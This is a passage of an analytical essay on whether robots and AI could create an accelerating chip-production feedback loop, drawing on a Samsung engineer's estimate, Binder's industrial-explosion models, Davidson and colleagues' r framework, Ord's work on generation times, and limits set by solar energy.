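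### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer used the delays to argue that chip production can probably be ruled out as a path to runaway AI progress. SEMI, the chip equipment makers' association, projects that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise that rate by at most a fifth to a third, to about 17 or 18% a year, over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of more than five.

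Humanoid robots would add little in this account. Machines already do nearly everything in a leading fab except maintenance and repair, and they are cleaner and more reliable than a general-purpose robot. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before trusting it. The engineer thinks even a perfect robot might raise output by less than 1%, by wasting fewer wafers. Fabs are short of technicians, but a new technician can learn an entry-level job in 8 to 10 weeks, though full qualification takes two years.

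The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV machines as 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is close to Patel's. The quarterly figure is wrong, and matches ASML's sales of all types of lithography machine, which were 67 and 66 in the second and third quarters of 2025. Correcting it strengthens the engineer's case, because ASML makes only a fourth as many EUV machines as that figure implies.

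The 14% baseline is more doubtful. The number of EUV machines in use is already growing by about 25% a year, faster than the engineer expects chip capacity to grow even with superhuman office workers. Capacity for these chips doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the number of machines, because newer chips need more EUV layers and memory makers use many of the machines. But the 14% projection was made before ASML's latest plans, so it is likely out of date.

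The estimate also depends heavily on the period it covers. A fab takes two to three years to build, so almost all the capacity that opens in the next two or three years will come from projects that companies have already started. Even a technology that arrived tomorrow could not change that much. The estimate is believable for those years but gives little information about later years, which matter most for the loop. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the analysis of bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess.

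The larger disagreement is about where the labour is. Sceptics point out that labour makes up only 20 to 30% of the cost of a modern fab. That sounds too little to hold anything up, but a standard economic model shows why the share is misleading. Suppose a fab's output depends on labour L and capital K as

output = L^0.25 × K^0.75

In this model, labour always receives a quarter of the income, whether workers are scarce or plentiful. Doubling labour alone raises output by 19%, while doubling both labour and machines doubles output. The 19% figure is close to the engineer's estimate for AI, largely because that estimate also assumes more workers in a fab with an almost fixed supply of machines.

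The chip production loop would also use robots and AI in the firms that make chipmaking machines and in their suppliers. If every firm in the chain spent a quarter of its costs on labour and the rest on goods from the next, labour across three tiers would make up 58% of the first firm's costs. This is only an illustration, since real suppliers also earn profits and have scarce knowledge, but it shows how a nearly empty fab can still depend on a lot of human work elsewhere. The engineer mentions ASML's suppliers as a constraint but considers robots mainly as technicians and builders of fabs.

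Other researchers do find that people are the limit. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that chip factories alone could supply more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing by 2034. An Nvidia H100 would need some 30 trillion years to perform that many operations. Advanced AI and robots would supply skilled work, so automation would ease the bottleneck if Negele and colleagues are right about it. The engineer, by contrast, expects machines and physical processes to keep limiting production.

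The engineer lists several developments that would weaken the case. One is ASML increasing its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Others are simulations accurate enough to predict yield without trial wafers, and a way to print chips without EUV machines. ASML's current plans would bring it to about 118 machines in 2028, which is well short of 200, but it would get there with human workers and existing buildings. Testing the loop itself would require robots in the optics workshops, which nobody has tried.

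### Can extra fabs make up for long delays?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* told Binder they suspected that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and that doubling their production every year with current technology would be difficult. The reader still thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

Binder, writing as djbinder, gave two reasons to doubt that chip factories would be a bottleneck. First, chips are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. In Binder's model, chips make up only about half of a data center's capital, and data centers are a tiny part of the fastest-growing economy. Second, an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more at once.

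Second, an economy growing at 0.59 a year, Binder's rate with ordinary construction delays, becomes almost six times larger in three years. If a fab takes three years to build, chip makers must always build for an economy almost six times its present size, which ties up a lot of capital in unfinished fabs. But even if this made chips six times as expensive, Binder tested a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs, and that slowed growth without stopping it.

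This answers the question for an economy that is already growing steadily. When fast growth begins, the fabs due to open are those ordered three years earlier, and too few were ordered. Binder drew this distinction in the reply, saying that the comment concerned an economy already arranged for fast growth. A further objection in the exchange was that everything depends on whether huge spending can expand a very complex industry with long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not at the first. Patel's figures for EUV machines also suggest that there is room for some early growth, followed by a tight limit.

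Binder promised to check for a chip bottleneck inside a larger sector, but the later model of the transition is even less detailed, and an essay Binder published in August 2026 gives no separate result for chip factories. The tenfold cost increase also represents a shortage poorly, because when ASML has sold every machine it can make, a buyer who pays ten times the price gets a machine that would have gone to somebody else.

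Chips are a small share of the economy, but this is only a reason to think they won't hold back industrial growth. A modest supply of chips may be enough to run factory robots, whereas the chip production loop is meant to multiply computing itself. Factories, power stations and robots could double every year or two while the stock of leading chips grew more slowly, producing an industrial explosion with a much weaker intelligence explosion.

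Older types of chips could fill part of the gap. Another reader suggested that EUV machines might be hard to multiply, but that production of less advanced chips could grow quickly. ASML sold 153 new lithography machines in the first half of 2026, and if Patel's yearly figure for EUV is right, roughly three quarters of them were older types. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, without any EUV machines. The A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as the H100 that followed it. A one-time threefold loss in speed equals about one and a half doublings, so using older chips would be worthwhile if it allowed several more doublings.

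Older chips would also need more electricity, wafers, memory and packaging for the same work. Huawei, which has no access to EUV machines, is far behind Nvidia in total output, though export controls on memory and other tools explain part of that gap. Fabs for older chips also take years to build, and many of their machines come from ASML. Older chips may be good enough to run factory robots, but developers training the most capable AI would probably keep competing for the new ones.

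## Would growth accelerate, and where would it stop?

If robots and fabs copied themselves at a constant rate, the stock of chips would grow exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. Growth would accelerate only if each doubling took less time than the last. Over many doublings, the difference between constant and accelerating growth rates becomes very large.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

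In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) judge whether a loop accelerates by r, the number of times output doubles when the total inputs so far double.

Suppose 200 units of machinery produce 20 units of output a year and the owner turns a tenth of it into new machinery. The stock grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once the stock reaches 400 units, it needs 4 new units to grow by 1%. If output has also doubled, to 40, a tenth of it is 4, so r is 1 and growth stays at 1%. If output has risen to 50, r is about 1.3 and growth speeds up to 1.25%. If output has risen only to 30, r is below 1 and growth slows.

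Human population accelerated in this way for most of history. It took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, then 660 years to double again, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it.

Davidson and colleagues estimate r for each loop and then guess how likely the loop is to accelerate without help from the other two:

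| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4, or less if current chip designs are near their limits | About 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1, with no figure given | About 80% |

Chip production gets the highest chance even though chip technology may have a higher r, because copying alone gives an r of 1. Twice as many robots and factories can build twice as much even if nobody has a new idea, whereas twice as many researchers may find very little once the easy discoveries are gone. If the robots also help improve robot technology at all, r rises above 1. Davidson and colleagues think this is likely, since AI running on the new chips could work on robot design.

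Scarce resources work against acceleration, since doubling the machinery less than doubles the output if miners have to dig deeper for poorer ore. Innovation has overcome such scarcity in the past, but usually over decades, and testing new mining methods or materials takes time however many robots are available. A loop that starts at exactly 1 also has little margin, so the 80% depends on improvements outweighing scarcity at every doubling.

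The percentages are rough judgements about technology alone, so the possibility of regulation or conflict lowers the real chance of acceleration. For a full-stack explosion, Davidson and colleagues add the r values of the three loops and estimate about a 90% chance of acceleration. They also warn that the loops could fail together. For example, both hardware loops weaken if extra compute doesn't produce much more intelligence.

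### Evidence from experience curves

The argument needs an estimate of how quickly robots and factories would get cheaper. An experience curve shows how the cost of a product falls as its makers produce more of it. If robots and the other machines needed to build them become twice as easy to make, the same industry can add them twice as fast, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots and collected figures from other sectors:

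| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

From these, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, which corresponds to an r between 2 and 1.2. The figure for the whole economy is three doublings, which gives an r of about 1.33. To cancel that acceleration, scarcity would have to cut the output of a given set of machines by about a fifth each time industry doubled in size.

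The whole-economy figure is probably the best guide, because robots are a small part of what a self-copying industry has to build. Machinery and buildings would have to get cheaper too, and several sectors in the table have improved much more slowly than the range of one to five implies. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of equipment with a poor learning curve and no substitute could delay everything else. The Moore's law figure doesn't apply here because it describes improvements in chips, which belong to the chip technology loop.

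### How long a 100,000-fold increase would take

Growing 100,000-fold takes 16.6 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, which is roughly what the models of automated industry suggest, and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling:

| Doublings | Time for each | Time for the group | Size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 years | 8 times the start |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 18 months | 64 times |
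| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 9 months | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 4.5 months | 4,096 times |
| 13 to 15 | About 3 weeks | About 10 weeks | 32,768 times |
| The last 1.6 | 11 days | 18 days | 100,000 times |

The whole increase takes about 5.9 years, compared with 16.6 years without any improvement in technology. The first three doublings take just over half of the 5.9 years but multiply the stock only eightfold, so the total depends heavily on the starting speed. If the first doubling took two years and the rest followed the same pattern, the total would be almost 12 years.

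The time the increase takes also depends on the learning rate. It would take 2 years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and 9 years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings. It would also take less time if the growth rate rose smoothly rather than in jumps, about 4.2 years instead of 5.9.

The last rows of the table are hard to believe for chips. A stock of chips that doubles every 11 days would need very different factories from today's, which take months to make a single wafer. If no doubling can take less than three months, the total rises to about 7.2 years. This minimum also reduces the effect of the learning rate, narrowing the range for one to five doublings from 2–9 years to about 5–9 years.

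### Why growth can't race to infinity

Without a floor, each group of three doublings in the example takes half as long as the one before. However many groups there are, the total never reaches six years, so the formula makes the stock of chips infinite by then. Many economic models of AI progress behave in the same way. They assume that a quantity A grows according to

dA/dt = kA^r

If r is above 1, A grows to infinity by a finite date. Researchers who use these models generally expect them to fail before then, but the equation doesn't show how.

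The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation leaves out the time each turn of a feedback loop takes. Each turn of a real loop adds a finite amount, so the total can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many turns fit in before it. If every turn takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and the total at the end of that year is still finite, however large the gain from each turn.

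The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the turns together take a finite time. If successive turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote even though the turns become arbitrarily short. The condition on the gains is much easier to meet, because they can even get smaller from turn to turn as long as their sum has no upper limit.

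Ord warns against using doubling times to judge whether growth would become infinite in a finite time. Suppose each turn of the loop takes a year, and successive turns multiply the chip stock by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Growth accelerates, with the doubling time falling from a year to about six weeks, but the stock is finite at every date because there is still only one turn a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they stop falling, a loop that multiplies its stock by the same factor each generation returns to exponential growth, at a faster rate than before. In the path Ord finds most plausible, an intelligence explosion starts with exponential growth at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally levels off.

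Ord's paper is about AI that improves AI and mentions chip manufacturing only in passing, so applying its result to fabs is an inference. Fabs would also have some floor, because concrete has to harden and a wafer has to go through its steps in order. It is less clear that they would return to plain exponential growth. If machines kept getting cheaper, each generation of factories could build more successors in the same time, and growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching an asymptote. The three-month floor in the example rules this out because it limits the doubling time itself.

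This is consistent with the 80% estimate, which only concerns whether growth would speed up once machines do the work, but it makes early measurements less useful for predicting the later stages. In Ord's view, an r above 1 over the first few doublings would be some evidence of a coming explosion, but how far the generation time can still fall also matters.

### How much room there is to grow

Every chip needs power, so energy sets the final limit in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Data centers used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3%. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to 10 to 30%. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases multiply to a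 factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would provide a further billionfold increase, or nine more orders of magnitude.

Both factors in the Earth-based estimate look too high by late 2026. AI data centers already had tens of gigawatts of capacity a year ago, and the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. AI's share of that electricity is probably near 1%, so it has room to grow 10- to 30-fold.

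The solar estimate is also hard to reach on land alone. Binder, in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), designs a thin, short-lived solar panel that turns about a quarter of sunlight into electricity. Covering all the land on Earth with it would supply 6 million gigawatts, about 330 times present energy use. A 3,000-fold increase would require much more efficient panels covering both land and oceans. With Binder's figure and the smaller rise in AI's share, the limit on Earth is closer to four orders of magnitude than five.

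Losing one order of magnitude makes little difference to the timing. In the example with a three-month floor, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 6.3 years, compared with 7.2 for a 100,000-fold increase. The nine orders of magnitude available in space would take 30 more doublings, or seven and a half years at the same pace. That assumes factories in space could copy themselves as fast as factories on Earth, which is pure speculation for now.

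### Could chips double in days?

Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. That is a billion times as many as companies had built by 2025. Extending the experience curves over such a large increase shortens a one-year doubling time to a few days on the cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the most optimistic. The last result is absurd, which shows that curves from ordinary industry are a poor guide to growth on this scale.

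Davidson and colleagues also argue from biology that very short doubling times are possible. A fruit fly takes about seven days to develop from egg to adult in warm conditions, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling the population roughly once a day. Each new fly has a brain, so the flies' total computing power doubles just as fast.

The comparison has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges: a fly's brain can't run any software you load onto it, as a computer chip can, and flexible computing power may take longer to make. But evolution probably didn't find the fastest way to copy computing power, so well-designed machines might double faster than flies. Forethought offers rats, whose population can double in about six weeks, as a more cautious comparison.

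Flies also have the advantage of eating food that other organisms have already made, while the chip production loop has to produce its own silicon, machines and electricity. Binder similarly argues that some algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

Binder's solar calculation is better evidence about speed because it covers a whole supply chain. A power system built from the thin panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make its parts. When the calculation also includes the factories that make those parts and the time needed to build them, the system could double in 16 days. The estimate relies on abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

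Energy supply alone would therefore not rule out doubling in weeks. But Binder thinks that robots and silicon chips could be a tighter constraint, because their supply chains are much longer, and that their limits are harder to work out from physical principles. Nobody has done a comparable calculation for a leading fab, and the fruit fly is a poor substitute for one.

### What more chips would buy

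Davidson and colleagues convert effective compute into jumps in capability. One jump is the size of the improvement between successive OpenAI language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In recent years, each jump has taken about 1,000 times as much effective compute. If that relationship holds, software could provide about four more jumps before reaching its limits, and chip technology could provide about two. Chip production could provide about two with energy from Earth, or about five with all the sun's energy.

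An industry that covered the planet would yield only two jumps because each jump requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If the stock of chips doubled every year and nothing else improved, a jump would take ten years. Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, which gives a jump every three years. Chip production would have to double about every three and a half months to match that pace without help from the other loops.

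The conversion leaves out the extra copies of existing systems that more chips could run. For research or factory work, 100,000 times as many copies might matter more than two jumps in capability.

It is also uncertain how much of the recent progress came from chips. Davidson and colleagues attributed the tenfold yearly growth to a 4.2-fold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which makes compute the larger factor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), however, Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

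If other companies' experience is similar, software could keep producing most of the progress while robots build the first fabs. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need chips to find and test new algorithms.

Progress from more chips and progress from better algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this barely distorts AI companies' measurements of algorithmic progress, because they probably take them every few months. But the effect could be considerable if the chip supply grew 100,000-fold,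 since new fabs would also make existing algorithms more valuable.
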